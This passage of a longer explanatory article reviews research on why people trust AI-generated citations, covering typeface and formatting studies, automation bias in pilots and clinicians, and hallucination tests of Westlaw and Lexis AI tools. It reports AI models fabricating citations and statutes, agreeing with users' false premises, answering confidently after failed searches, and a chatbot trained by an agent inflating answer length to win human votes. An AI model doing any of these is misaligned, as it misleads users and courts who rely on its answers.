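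David Dunning, a psychologist then at Cornell, analysed 45,524 responses, scoring each from 5 (strong agreement) to −5 (strong disagreement). Baskerville, an 18th-century book typeface, drew the most agreement, about 1.5% more than the average for the other typefaces. According to Pentagram, the design firm that republished Morris's essay as a booklet, Morris concluded that typeface affects whether people believe a message.

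The evidence for that is thin. Dunning calculated a p-value of 0.0068 for Baskerville, just below his threshold of 0.0083, which he got by dividing the usual 0.05 by six, the number of typefaces. That correction allows for six comparisons, but not for the choice between different ways of scoring the answers. Slightly more people agreed with the passage in Helvetica than in Baskerville, and Baskerville led only when Dunning gave more weight to confident answers.

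The quiz used a single passage, and nobody checked that every reader's screen displayed the intended typeface. Dunning thought Baskerville might have done well because it looks formal, but he would then have expected Computer Modern, the typeface of many mathematics papers, to do well too, and it didn't. A website owner later tested four typefaces, including Baskerville, on a sample of 142,983 and found only trivial differences in how long people spent reading, but the test didn't measure what they believed.

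Even if the result is real, Baskerville won over only one or two readers in every hundred.

### Brain images and trivial graphs

In 2008 David McCabe and Alan Castel reported that a picture of a brain made science articles more convincing. According to Lumen Learning's *The Replication Crisis*, they had 156 students read three articles and rate how much sense each made scientifically. Every student saw one article with a brain image, one with a bar graph and one without a picture.

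Michael, Newman and colleagues had hoped to build on this result. When their attempts failed, they repeated the original study in ten experiments with nearly 2,000 people, reported in *On the (non)persuasive power of a brain image* (2013). After combining their results with the original data, they concluded that a brain image had little or no influence. According to BPS Research Digest's *Are we now blasé about brain scans?* (2013), the picture may have added nothing because the news story in the repeat experiments already contained persuasive neuroscience language. Similarly, a handsome layout might add little to a page already full of case names and docket numbers.

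Aner Tal and Brian Wansink made a similar claim about graphs in 2014. In their first experiment, about 60 people read a description of a drug. Of those who also saw a simple bar graph, 97% believed the drug worked, compared with 68% of those who saw only the text. The graph only repeated information from the text, so Tal and Wansink concluded that it persuaded people by looking scientific. In 2018, Pierre Dragicevic and Yvonne Jansen published four replications of the experiment, with 623 people in total. The text was no more persuasive with the graph than without it, and sometimes less so. If the graph helped at all, it made the drug's effect slightly easier to understand.

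The small size of Tal and Wansink's experiment is one reason to distrust such a large effect. For two equal groups to differ by enough to be statistically significant, the difference in standard deviations has to be at least about

d = 2 × √(2 ÷ n)

where n is the number of people in each group. With 30 in each, that is 0.52. If the true effect of a graph were 0.1, an experiment of this size would either miss it or exaggerate it at least fivefold, and journals are more likely to publish the exaggeration. Morris had the opposite problem. With roughly 7,600 readers for each typeface, a difference of about 0.03 is enough, so a significant result can still be too small to matter.

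Print contrast also seemed to affect belief, but it too had weaker results in later tests. The best guess for typefaces and decorative pictures is an effect size well below 0.2, which psychologists call small.

### Court captions and conference templates

Unlike a decorative picture, the layout of a legal or scholarly document used to take money or training to produce. A US court filing opens with a caption that names the court, the parties and the case number. California's state courts also require numbered lines down the left margin, so that a judge can refer to page 4, line 12. Lawyers used to buy pre-numbered paper and employ secretaries who knew each court's rules. A filing that looked right had therefore probably come from a law office, which was likely to own the law reports needed to check its citations.

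A typeset page in two columns used to be good evidence that a paper had passed review, because setting type was expensive and publishers generally did it only after reviewers had accepted an article. Many computer-science conferences now give authors their templates before submission, so a rejected paper looks almost the same as an accepted one. A consultancy's house style, with its cover, charts and numbered recommendations, once suggested that a team of analysts had spent weeks on the work and that a partner had read it.

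Software now makes professional formatting almost effortless. Word processors come with templates for pleadings, conferences provide free style files, and a language model can fill in a caption or write the code for a two-column paper in seconds. Careless authors can format a document as easily as careful ones, so layout no longer helps readers tell them apart. Courts and conferences can also reject documents that break their formatting rules, so judges and reviewers see few whose formatting might make them suspicious.

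Even a genuine house style can mislead readers, because it indicates who produced a report but not whether anyone looked up its sources. In 2025 Deloitte's Australian firm agreed to refund part of its fee for a government report that contained fabricated references.

Nobody knows how much templates influence readers, because no experiment seems to have given judges or reviewers the same text with and without a template. Steven Schwartz mentioned captions in *Mata*, but his account is weak evidence.

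### Bold text and votes between chatbots

Chatbots also differ in how they format answers. In *User Prompting Strategies and ChatGPT Contextual Adaptation Shape Conversational Information-Seeking Experiences* (2025), ChatGPT's answers averaged about eleven pieces of bold text, seven bullet points and two or three headings. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025) found that each model had a characteristic formatting style, and that many of Claude's answers had no bold text or headings.

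LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) estimated how formatting affects votes on Chatbot Arena, a voting website like Search Arena. The method, called style control, adds features of the answers to the Bradley–Terry model that ranks the chatbots. For each feature, LMSYS calculated

difference = (amount in A − amount in B) ÷ (amount in A + amount in B)

and put the results on a common scale. If one answer has ten bold phrases and the other has five, the difference is 5 ÷ 15, or 0.33, before the rescaling. The coefficient for length was 0.249, so an answer that is one standard deviation longer on this scale has a 56% chance of beating one from an equally strong model. For bold text it was 0.019, which gives a chance of 50.5%.

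Three later analyses used similar methods. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and colleagues) repeated the Chatbot Arena analysis in April 2025 and added tone and emojis. *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) had ten AI agents each train a chatbot, then collected people's votes on the results in two rounds. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) studied Compar:IA, a voting website that the French government runs.

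| Feature | Chatbot Arena, 2024 | Chatbot Arena, 2025 | RSI Arena, first round | RSI Arena, second round | Compar:IA, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | 0.238 | 0.169 | 0.394 | 0.080 |
| Lists | 0.031 | 0.020 | 0.294 | 0.222 | 0.017 |
| Headings | 0.024 | 0.029 | −0.007 | 0.117 | 0.066 |
| Bold text | 0.019 | 0.014 | 0.223 | −0.007 | 0.104 |

(The Compar:IA column gives natural logarithms of the published odds ratios. Its scale is different, because Zilinskas and colleagues did not divide by the total, and they also adjusted for vocabulary and readability.)

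The columns differ on which kind of formatting matters, partly because the features tend to occur together. When LMSYS left length out of the calculation, the coefficient for lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111, since long answers usually contain more lists. RSI Arena's figures are also imprecise because they come from only 795 votes in the first round and 1,096 in the second. The uncertainty intervals for bold text in the two rounds overlap. Longer answers, however, tend to win across the studies. In RSI Arena's first round, the longer answer won 72% of the votes that had a winner.

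Compar:IA has far more data than RSI Arena, with 137,113 votes in its formatting analysis. Before adjustment for length, an answer with one standard deviation more bold text had 19% higher odds of winning. The figure was 30.1% when people voted after a single question and 7.4% when they had asked follow-up questions first. Voters may rely less on appearance once they have seen more of what each model can do. But users choose whether to continue, so the two groups may differ in other ways. Bold text was also more strongly associated with winning in conversations about law than in those about most other subjects.

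A well-organised answer may actually be better, so none of this proves that formatting misleads anyone. Zilinskas and colleagues compared their rankings with seven tests of the models' abilities. If formatting were only a distraction, adjusting for it should have brought the rankings closer to the test results. Instead, agreement fell slightly on all seven tests, although none of the changes was statistically clear.

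People can also vote for an answer because it is easy to scan, without believing it any more. Wu and Aji's *Style Over Substance* came closer to measuring how much accuracy matters to raters by collecting ratings of deliberately flawed answers. Answers with factual errors were rated higher than answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes.

Developers can train models to satisfy these preferences. Before RSI Arena's second round, each agent received the votes on its own chatbot and had three days to improve it. The median answer from the chatbot trained by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash grew from 61 tokens (short pieces of text, often a word or part of one) to 508. The chatbot's rating improved more than any other's, even after Huang and colleagues adjusted for length and formatting.

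### The same text as an article, a chat or a forum post

Two sets of experiments kept the words the same and changed how they were presented. In *Conversational presentation mode increases credibility judgements during information search with ChatGPT*, Anderl, Klein and colleagues (2024) gave 1,222 people short general-knowledge texts, some of which contained errors. Participants read them on a static encyclopedia page, watched a chatbot type them out or heard a voice assistant speak them. In both experiments, people were better at telling accurate texts from faulty ones when they read them on the static page than when they heard them from the voice assistant. The static page's advantage over the chatbot was statistically significant only in the second experiment (p = 0.029, against 0.212 in the first).

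In *Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums*, Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero (2026) showed 405 people in Poland four health texts presented as online articles, ChatGPT conversations or forum posts. The format made no difference to how credible people found the true texts. The false texts were rated, on average, 2.17 out of 5 for credibility as articles, 2.56 as ChatGPT conversations and 2.83 as forum posts, on a scale starting at 1.

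The article, which came with a photograph, was the least believed format for the false texts, the opposite of what we would expect if a professional layout simply made text more believable. People may read an article more critically than a conversation. But the study used only two false texts, one promoting urine therapy and the other denying that most people with high blood pressure need medication. The forum posts also came from a username that suggested medical expertise, so their higher ratings may have had little to do with layout. Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero also excluded 49 people who misidentified the format afterwards, which may have made the three groups less comparable.

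Neither team varied headings, lists or bold text while keeping everything else the same, the experiment that Zilinskas and colleagues call for. In any case, a chatbot's formatting directly affects only the person who reads the answer in the chat. Once that person copies a citation into a brief or manuscript, the bullet points and bold text usually disappear, and the citation takes on the document's formatting.

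## Automation bias and reduced checking

Anyone who copies a citation from a chatbot into a brief can look it up first. Research on why people skip such checks began in aviation, after computers had taken over much of the navigation and fault diagnosis. Some pilots looked at the computer instead of their other instruments. *Automation Bias*, by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, calls this use of the computer's output "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing".

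People with automation bias make errors of commission when they follow wrong output without checking it or despite contrary evidence, as when a lawyer files an invented case because a chatbot supplied it. They make errors of omission when they miss a problem because the machine didn't flag it, as when an editor checks a reference list only with software and the software passes a fake citation.

Complacency means watching a machine less closely than its error rate warrants. It can last for months without causing harm if the machine happens to be right. In a 2010 review, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey argued that complacency and automation bias overlap because both depend on where people direct their attention. They found complacency mainly in people, including experts, who were handling several tasks at once.

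Automation bias can occur without fluent text, as when a pilot trusts a warning light too much. It also differs from the truth-default, which concerns trust in people. In *Mata*, automation bias may help explain why Steven Schwartz trusted ChatGPT, but not why his colleague Peter LoDuca trusted Schwartz.

### Students at a flight simulator

Skitka's *Automation*, a late-1990s report to NASA, describes an experiment with 80 students. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching four gauges and a map. They also pressed a button whenever a gauge went into the red or their aircraft passed a marked point. Half had a monitoring aid that announced these events and told them what to press. The experimenters warned them that the aid could fail but said that the gauges and map were always right.

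Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on six more. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Although the correct information was on the screen, students with the aid followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

The students thought the aid was fallible. On average they guessed that it announced 81% of events, when it actually announced 94%. The more often students thought it gave wrong instructions, the fewer wrong instructions they followed (a correlation of −0.44). Skitka's text reverses this result, as if trusting the aid had protected people, but the question asked how often the aid failed. Students who felt that the aid had taken over some of their responsibility followed more wrong instructions (a correlation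 of 0.66).

Students who had the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events compared with 84 for those without it, so using it was sensible even though it introduced new mistakes.

In a second experiment, 144 students worked alone or in pairs. Having a partner reduced neither kind of error, though the partners also had multiplication problems to do. A co-signing lawyer with other cases is in a similar position. Neither telling students that they must verify every instruction nor showing the word "Verify" beside each one helped significantly. Students who learned about both kinds of error beforehand followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training, but they missed just as many unannounced events.

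Mosier and colleagues also tested professional pilots. Making some of them accountable for their performance had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check more and make fewer errors, but they may have been more careful to begin with.

### Right answers that turn wrong

Later research moved into medicine, where a common measure is the "negative consultation", in which someone switches from a right answer to a wrong one after seeing the machine's advice. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) reports that a 2012 review by Kate Goddard and colleagues found rates of 6% to 11%.

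Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue. The experts first worked alone, then repeated the task after a two-week break with estimates from a working AI system. An answer counted as right if it fell on the correct side of 25%, the level that one kind of DNA test requires.

In 560 judgments made with AI, the experts changed their answer to agree with it 67 times. Of those changes, 29 corrected a mistake and 38, or about 7% of all judgments, replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

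That 7% could understate or overstate automation bias. Its denominator includes judgments in which the AI was right or the expert was already wrong, so the rate among experts who were initially right and saw wrong advice must be higher. But experts may also change their minds about a borderline image without any advice, and no group repeated the task without advice to show how often this happens.

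To measure how far the experts moved towards the AI, Rosbach and colleagues used this formula:

reliance = |final − first| ÷ (|final − AI| + |final − first|)

Someone who first says 20%, sees an AI estimate of 40% and settles on 30% has a reliance of 0.5. The experts' average reliance was 0.51. It rose from 0.48 to 0.54 when they had only ten seconds per image, and more experienced experts relied on the AI less. There were 19 harmful switches both with and without the time limit, but the wrong answers were off by an average of 28 percentage points with it and 19 without it.

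Two more medical results show how much the rate of accepting automated errors varies. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease medicine, cites research in which clinicians accepted a quarter of the wrong automated diagnoses of an irregular heartbeat. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists using AI made 5,264 observations. The AI was wrong in 120 of them, and in 12 of those a pathologist adopted its error and did worse as a result.

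| Study | What the figure counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Skitka, first experiment | Wrong instructions that students followed | 65% |
| Skitka, second experiment | Wrong instructions that students followed | 54% |
| Heart diagnoses in *Black Box Warning* | Wrong automated diagnoses that clinicians accepted | About 25% |
| Lung pathology trial | Wrong AI predictions that caused harm when adopted | 10% |
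| Rosbach and colleagues | Right answers overturned, out of all judgments made with AI | 7% |

The rates differ partly because the studies counted different things. The lung trial's rate is 10% of the wrong predictions but only 0.2% of all observations. The conditions also differed, since Skitka's students had to respond within seconds while steering, and the pathologists could concentrate on one image. Someone checking citations can take longer than either group, but may have forty to check before a deadline.

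### Planted errors in a chatbot's advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial in Pakistan in which 44 physicians diagnosed six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from GPT-4o. All had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. For half the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

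Physicians with the faulty recommendations scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those with correct ones. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 points. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the gap on those cases was about 28 points. The effect on physicians who read the faulty advice was probably larger, because only about 70% of each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

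The comparison group received correct advice, though, which may explain part of the gap. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether the misled physicians did worse than they would have done alone.

People may still follow wrong advice when they are shown reasons for it. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), Chanda, Wies and colleagues found that physicians resisted wrong advice much less often when a citation seemed to support it.

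### When rejecting a suggestion takes more work

A lawyer who discovers that a case is fake has to find a real one to replace it or rewrite the argument. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested 2,784 participants to see whether this sort of extra work makes people more willing to accept wrong suggestions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites their experiment.

Each participant saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each table came with a statement such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI", and the participant had to say whether it was correct. The researchers wrote the statements themselves to control the errors. Some participants only had to click "incorrect" to reject a figure, while others also had to type the right one.

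People who had to type a correction accepted more of the wrong figures. They also rejected fewer of the right ones, so their overall accuracy was no lower, at 68% compared with 66% for the others, and the difference disappeared in a fuller statistical model. The extra work apparently made people more likely to say "correct" whether or not the figure was right. With citations, missing more fakes to avoid some needless lookups would be a bad trade, because a missed fake usually does far more harm.

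The kind of error mattered much more than the typing. Participants caught 82% of figures with a wrong digit and about 77% of those taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of the mistakes they could see only by applying the reporting rules. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, likewise concludes that people defer to AI more as its output becomes harder to verify. But some of Beck's participants may have checked carefully and misunderstood the rules, so the 31% doesn't measure deference alone. A bonus for the most accurate tenth made no difference, which also suggests that lack of effort was not the main obstacle.

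### How a mostly correct tool discourages checking

Looking up a genuine citation takes a few minutes and turns up nothing wrong. If a tool fabricates a share p of its citations, and the errors are independent, the chance that n lookups in a row find no fake is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If an AI tool fabricates 1% of its citations, a lawyer who looks up 50 has a 61% chance of finding them all genuine. At 10%, the chance is about 0.5%. A lawyer using the less reliable tool will therefore almost certainly find a fake and have a reason to keep checking, while one using the more reliable tool may find none after hours of work, stop checking, and include the next fake in a brief.

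That experience can also mislead the user about the risk. Models tend to cite famous papers more accurately than obscure ones, so someone who has tested a model on famous papers may trust it too much on a narrow topic, where a fabricated citation is more likely.

Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh found evidence for this kind of learning in a 1993 flight simulation. After about 20 minutes, people caught far fewer of an automated monitor's failures if its reliability had stayed constant than if it had varied. When monitoring was their only task, they caught most failures either way. People seem to have turned their attention to other work because the monitor had been consistent.

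*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a more recent study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the product's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Radiologists at every level of experience rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the least experienced got 20% right, the moderately experienced 25% and the most experienced 46%.

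Every radiologist saw the ten correct suggestions first, so the study can't show how much those suggestions contributed. Beck and colleagues did vary the start, making the first three figures either all right or all wrong, but this made no difference to how people handled the other seven. Three examples may be too few to form a habit, and participants also had to judge every figure with the source table in front of them, which chatbot users don't have to do.

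### Checking five citations out of forty

People who have neither the time to check everything nor the nerve to check nothing often look up a few citations. Suppose a brief has 40 citations, two of them fabricated, and a reader picks five at random. The reader misses both fakes only if both are among the 35 left unchecked. The chance of that is 35/40 for one fake and then 34/39 for the other, so the chance of finding at least one is

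1 − (35 × 34) ÷ (40 × 39) ≈ 24%

More generally, for N citations with K fakes and n random checks,

P(at least one fake found) = 1 − C(N − K, n) ÷ C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. This assumes that every lookup gives the right answer.

| Citations checked, out of 40 with 2 fakes | Chance of finding at least one fake |
|---|---|
| 5 | 24% |
| 10 | 44% |
| 20 | 76% |
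| 31 | 95% |
| 39 | 100% |

Spot checks are more likely to catch a fake when fakes are common. The Arizona disability brief had three non-existent cases among 19 citations, so five random lookups would have exposed at least one about 62% of the time. By contrast, if a paper has one fake among 39 references, the median number in Sakai and colleagues' collection, five random lookups would find it 13% of the time.

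Finding no fakes in a small sample is also weaker evidence than it feels. Suppose one brief in ten has two fakes among its 40 citations and the rest have none. If a reader looks up five citations in a brief and all are real, the chance that it contains fakes falls from 10% to about 8%. A reader who then feels safe and stops has little more reason for confidence than before. If the brief does contain two fakes, both are among the 35 unchecked citations, where they make up a slightly larger share than they did of the original 40.

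Few people choose their samples at random. A reader who looks up the cases that sound familiar, or the ones with working links, will mostly pick genuine ones. Readers are more likely to find a fake if they start with the obscure citations that the argument depends on. Several readers can also share the work. Three reviewers who each checked five citations at random would find at least one of the two fakes 56% of the time, provided that none of them skipped the checks and relied on the others.

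One confirmed fake citation is a good reason to look up all the rest, because a writer who didn't check that one probably didn't check the others.

### Distrusting AI and following it anyway

Other research has found that people distrust machines. Berkeley Dietvorst and two colleagues showed in 2015 that people who had seen an algorithm make mistakes avoided it afterwards, even when it did better than humans. In 2024 Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi reported experiments in which 4,976 people in the United States and Britain rated news headlines as less accurate when they were labelled as AI-generated. The label lowered ratings of both true and false headlines, including those that people had written. This effect was about a third as large as that of labelling a headline false.

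This doesn't contradict the research on automation bias, because people can think less of a machine and still fail to check it. The students in Skitka's study underestimated how reliable their aid was, yet they followed about two-thirds of its wrong instructions. People in a label experiment can give a text a lower rating with little effort, but to act on the same doubt about a citation, they have to look it up in a database.

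People also don't always distrust AI advice. Rosbach and colleagues note that people typically move about 30% of the way towards another person's advice, whereas the pathologists in their study moved about halfway towards the AI's. The tasks were different, so the comparison is rough, but it gives no sign that experts discount a number because a machine produced it.

Seeing an algorithm fail can lead people to avoid it, but only if they notice the failure. A lawyer who looks up a case cited by a chatbot and finds nothing may never use the chatbot again, but one who files the citation without checking won't learn of the problem until somebody complains. Judges and reviewers usually see no label saying that a citation came from AI, because it reaches them under a lawyer's or author's name, so they have no reason to apply any distrust they have of AI.

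Scepticism about AI seems to make some difference among people who know a suggestion is AI-generated. Beck and colleagues surveyed 1,230 of their participants a week before the task. Those who were more sceptical of AI accepted fewer wrong figures and were more accurate overall, after adjustment for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent. They also rejected more of the right figures, so part of their advantage came from general suspicion. Participants had to judge the figures by reading the table, whereas someone who suspects a citation can look it up and keep it in the brief if it is genuine.

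## Legal research brands and trust in their AI tools

American lawyers usually check that a case exists by looking it up on Westlaw, owned by Thomson Reuters, or Lexis, owned by LexisNexis. Both companies collect court decisions in searchable databases, so a lawyer who found a case there could be almost certain that a court had decided it, though the lawyer still had to read it. Both databases also mark cases that later courts have rejected, Westlaw with a red flag and Lexis with symbols called Shepard's signals. So when a lawyer said that some research came from Westlaw, colleagues learned a good deal about its quality.

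Since 2023 the two companies have also sold AI tools that write answers to legal questions. A decision that a lawyer retrieves from Westlaw is a copy of what a court issued, but an AI tool's answer under the same brand is written by a language model, which can describe a genuine case wrongly. Thomson Reuters' *AI legal research comparison for small law firms* encourages customers to connect the database with the AI tool, inviting them to "cite with confidence" using AI that draws on content "your small firm already trusts". Firms came to trust that content by reading real decisions, so their trust isn't evidence of how well a model interprets them.

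No experiment seems to have shown lawyers the same AI answer with and without the Westlaw name, so it is unclear whether the brand makes them check less.

### *Varghese* in the databases

Legal research databases have contained the text of an invented case, *Varghese*, because Judge Castel attached it to his opinion in *Mata*. UNC Law Library recounts that Castel stamped the pages with a warning not to cite them, but the publishers copied the text into their systems. For a few days, a search for the case could have returned several pages of it inside a real federal opinion.

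The fake case *Varghese* seems to have done little harm in other courts. By June 2026, Lexis listed 289 citations of *Mata* by other courts. Only one other court had cited *Varghese*, and it did so to illustrate the danger of fake cases in a ruling that disciplined a lawyer.

Westlaw and Lexis now put a warning above any opinion that discusses fabricated citations. Westlaw's editors add a note that AI tools probably generated the citations and that links are unavailable. In June 2026 Lexis was introducing a pink triangle with a red exclamation mark. It also planned to tell users what was wrong with each citation, such as an invented case name paired with a real volume and page number, or a false quotation from a real case.

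These warnings appear only if a court has recognised the fake. When a judge unknowingly relies on an invented case, as Judge Wingate did in Mississippi, the publisher receives a genuine opinion with nothing in it to prompt a warning.

### How a legal AI tool can go wrong

Legal AI tools typically use retrieval, which searches the company's database for documents whose wording or meaning resembles the question. In *Hallucination-Free?* (2025), Magesh, Surani and colleagues, mostly at Stanford University, tested three such tools and compared each tool's answers with the documents it had retrieved.

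Sometimes the search finds the wrong documents. When asked about the "moral wrong doctrine", which concerns mistakes of fact in criminal trials, Lexis+ AI relied on a source about moral turpitude, an unrelated idea with a similar name. When asked for notable opinions by Luther A. Wilgarten, a fictional judge, it offered *Luther v. Locke*. That case is real, so the citation would pass an existence check, but another judge decided it. The search probably found it because the plaintiff was called Luther.

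When a search fails, the model should ideally report that it found nothing suitable. Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, tested whether models do this. For each of 5,314 questions, a model read a passage from a court opinion and had to pick, from several holdings, the one the court had cited a case for. In 1,670 of the questions, Demir had replaced the right holding with one from another case, so the correct answer was "none of these". Six ordinary language models still chose a holding in 38% to 86% of those questions. Most of the six were cheap models, they ran on low reasoning settings, and none was a Westlaw or Lexis product, so the percentages may not apply to commercial tools. But a legal research tool built on a model that does this would give a confident answer after a failed search.

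The model can also misread a case even when the search finds the right one. In *Robers v. United States*, the Supreme Court held that a bank does not recover any of the money it lost on a fraudulent loan merely by receiving the property that secured the loan. Westlaw's tool cited *Robers* for the opposite rule. In another answer, it presented a company's announcement about its own video game as the court's ruling.

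Other answers relied on law that no longer applied. Lexis+ AI described a rule on searching cars as valid and cited *People v. Lopez*, the decision that had overruled it. When asked about abortion, it gave a test that the Supreme Court had abandoned in 2022 and linked to *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds*, a real case that describes the old test. Lexis showed a positive Shepard's symbol beside *Reynolds*. The symbol was accurate, since no court had overturned *Reynolds* itself, but a lawyer could easily have taken it as approval of the answer.

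Westlaw's tool sometimes took a statement from an overruled case and gave no citation for it. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the software added citations after writing the text and left out any case with a red flag. If so, a feature meant to protect lawyers removed the citation that could have shown them the case was overruled.

The model behind a legal research tool can make up text. Westlaw's tool described a nonexistent paragraph of the federal bankruptcy rules, apparently after retrieving a 1996 court decision on the subject. Magesh and colleagues also mention a 2024 report that Lexis+ AI had cited cases from 2025.

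The table shows how often each cause contributed to a faulty answer. The percentages in a column can add up to more than 100 because some answers had several causes.

| Cause | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | Ask Practical Law AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search found poor sources | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| Source did not apply, or was no longer good law | 38% | 23% | 34% |
| Model reasoned badly | 28% | 61% | 49% |
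| Model went along with the user's mistake | 6% | 0% | 3% |

Westlaw's search often found relevant cases, but the model then misread them. Because the cited case is on the right subject, a reader can find the error only by checking whether the case supports the claim.

### The Stanford results

Magesh and colleagues wrote or collected 202 questions and registered them publicly before the test, so that nobody could accuse them of picking ones the products got wrong. Eighty were general research questions, including some from bar exam courses, and 70 concerned a particular court or a recent change in the law. Another 30 asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 contained a false assumption. The team entered the questions into the products between March and May 2024 and graded the answers by hand. A second grader, who had only the written instructions, agreed with the original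 grade on 85% of 48 sampled answers.

They counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support it. For example, an answer that correctly said the US Constitution protects same-sex marriage but cited *Miranda v. Arizona* would count as hallucinated, because *Miranda* is about police questioning. They counted an answer as incomplete if the tool declined to respond, missed the point or gave no sources.

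| Product | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, as a share of complete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | about 46% |

(The last column is derived from the others.) Ask Practical Law AI, another Thomson Reuters product, searches only the company's own guides for lawyers, which explains why so many of its answers were incomplete. All three products hallucinated less often than GPT-4 did without a search tool. But when the two Thomson Reuters products gave a direct answer, it was not significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4's. Westlaw's answers were the longest, averaging 350 words compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI, so each had more chances to include an error.

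These figures are often wrongly quoted as the rate at which the products invent cases. The paper's definition of hallucination is much broader, and none of the 20 hallucinations listed in its tables is an invented case. The questions were also deliberately difficult, so the error rate in everyday use may have been lower.

The first version of the study left out Westlaw's main AI tool because Thomson Reuters had refused three requests for access. LawNext's *In Redo of Its Study, Stanford Finds Westlaw's AI Hallucinates* (2024) reports that critics objected to the omission. Thomson Reuters then gave the researchers access. The main tool gave about twice as many accurate answers as the product they had tested in its place, but also about twice as many hallucinated ones.

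The companies had promised much more. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". Casetext, which Thomson Reuters later bought for $650 million, said that its assistant CoCounsel "does not make up facts". A Thomson Reuters executive said that retrieval cut hallucinations "to nearly zero". The LexisNexis claim could be true if it meant only that every link opened a real document, but even the answer about Judge Wilgarten met that standard.

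Both companies have since been more careful in their claims. When LexisNexis released a new version in 2024, it said that its "promise is not perfection", though it still called the linked citations hallucination-free. In a Thomson Reuters Institute article, *GenAI hallucinations are still pervasive in legal filings*, Warren (2025) wrote that no generative AI tool will be right every time and that lawyers must check its work.

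### Testing the newer products

The tools in the Stanford study are now out of date. LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* notes that the study did not cover Protégé, which Lexis released in January 2025, or the version of CoCounsel that Westlaw released that August. Demir and *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (2026) still cite the study's figures as evidence about legal AI tools.

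The best recent test, *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026), covers a narrower task, comparing the laws of all fifty states, for which Westlaw and Lexis both sell tools. The researchers asked the tools 1,647 yes-or-no questions about unemployment insurance and checked the answers against tables compiled by lawyers at the US Department of Labor. Westlaw's tool was right 58% of the time and Lexis+ AI 64%. Answering yes to every question would have scored 50%, according to the paper.

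Westlaw's tool answered yes too often. It found 91% of the state laws in the tables but also reported 596 that were not in them. Lexis+ AI wrongly reported only 97 laws but found just 29% of those in the tables. When the question was whether a state could recover overpaid food stamps from someone's unemployment benefits, Westlaw's tool wrongly answered yes for 20 states, in some cases because it had misread a real statute about child support.

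The scores have several limitations. The Labor Department's tables had gaps, and five of the 47 apparent Westlaw false alarms that Afane and colleagues checked were correct. Some members of the team had helped build a competing research tool, which scored 83%, or 92% after the team corrected the tables for it. They did not make the same full correction for Westlaw or Lexis. Westlaw also accepted only 300 characters per question, so the team had to cut most of the background. On 24 questions, Lexis+ AI's accuracy rose from 66% to 83% when the team asked about three states at a time instead of all fifty.

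None of this measures how often the tools invent or misdescribe court cases. An October 2025 test of legal research came closer, and legal and general AI products matched or beat lawyers' accuracy in it, according to LawNext's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025). But the two biggest brands were apparently missing. Vaquill AI's *Lexis AI vs Westlaw AI vs Vaquill comparison* states that Westlaw declined to take part in the 2025 tests and that Lexis withdrew, though Vaquill sells a rival product. *Why Legal AI Needs a New Standard* (Alexander, 2026) describes Thomson Reuters' own testing programme, but a company's tests of its own product are no substitute for independent ones.

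Users' accounts suggest that the old problems persisted in 2025. One public defender interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) had asked the Westlaw and Lexis tools questions such as whether Missouri recognises temporary insanity as a defence. The answers sounded reasonable, but the cited cases often did not match the tools' descriptions of them.

### *Lacey v. State Farm*

Jackie Lacey sued the insurer State Farm in federal court in Los Angeles, and the two sides disagreed about which documents State Farm could keep confidential. The court appointed Michael Wilner, a retired magistrate judge, as special master to settle the dispute. His order in *Lacey v. State Farm* (C.D. Cal. 2025) describes his reading of her lawyers' ten-page brief.

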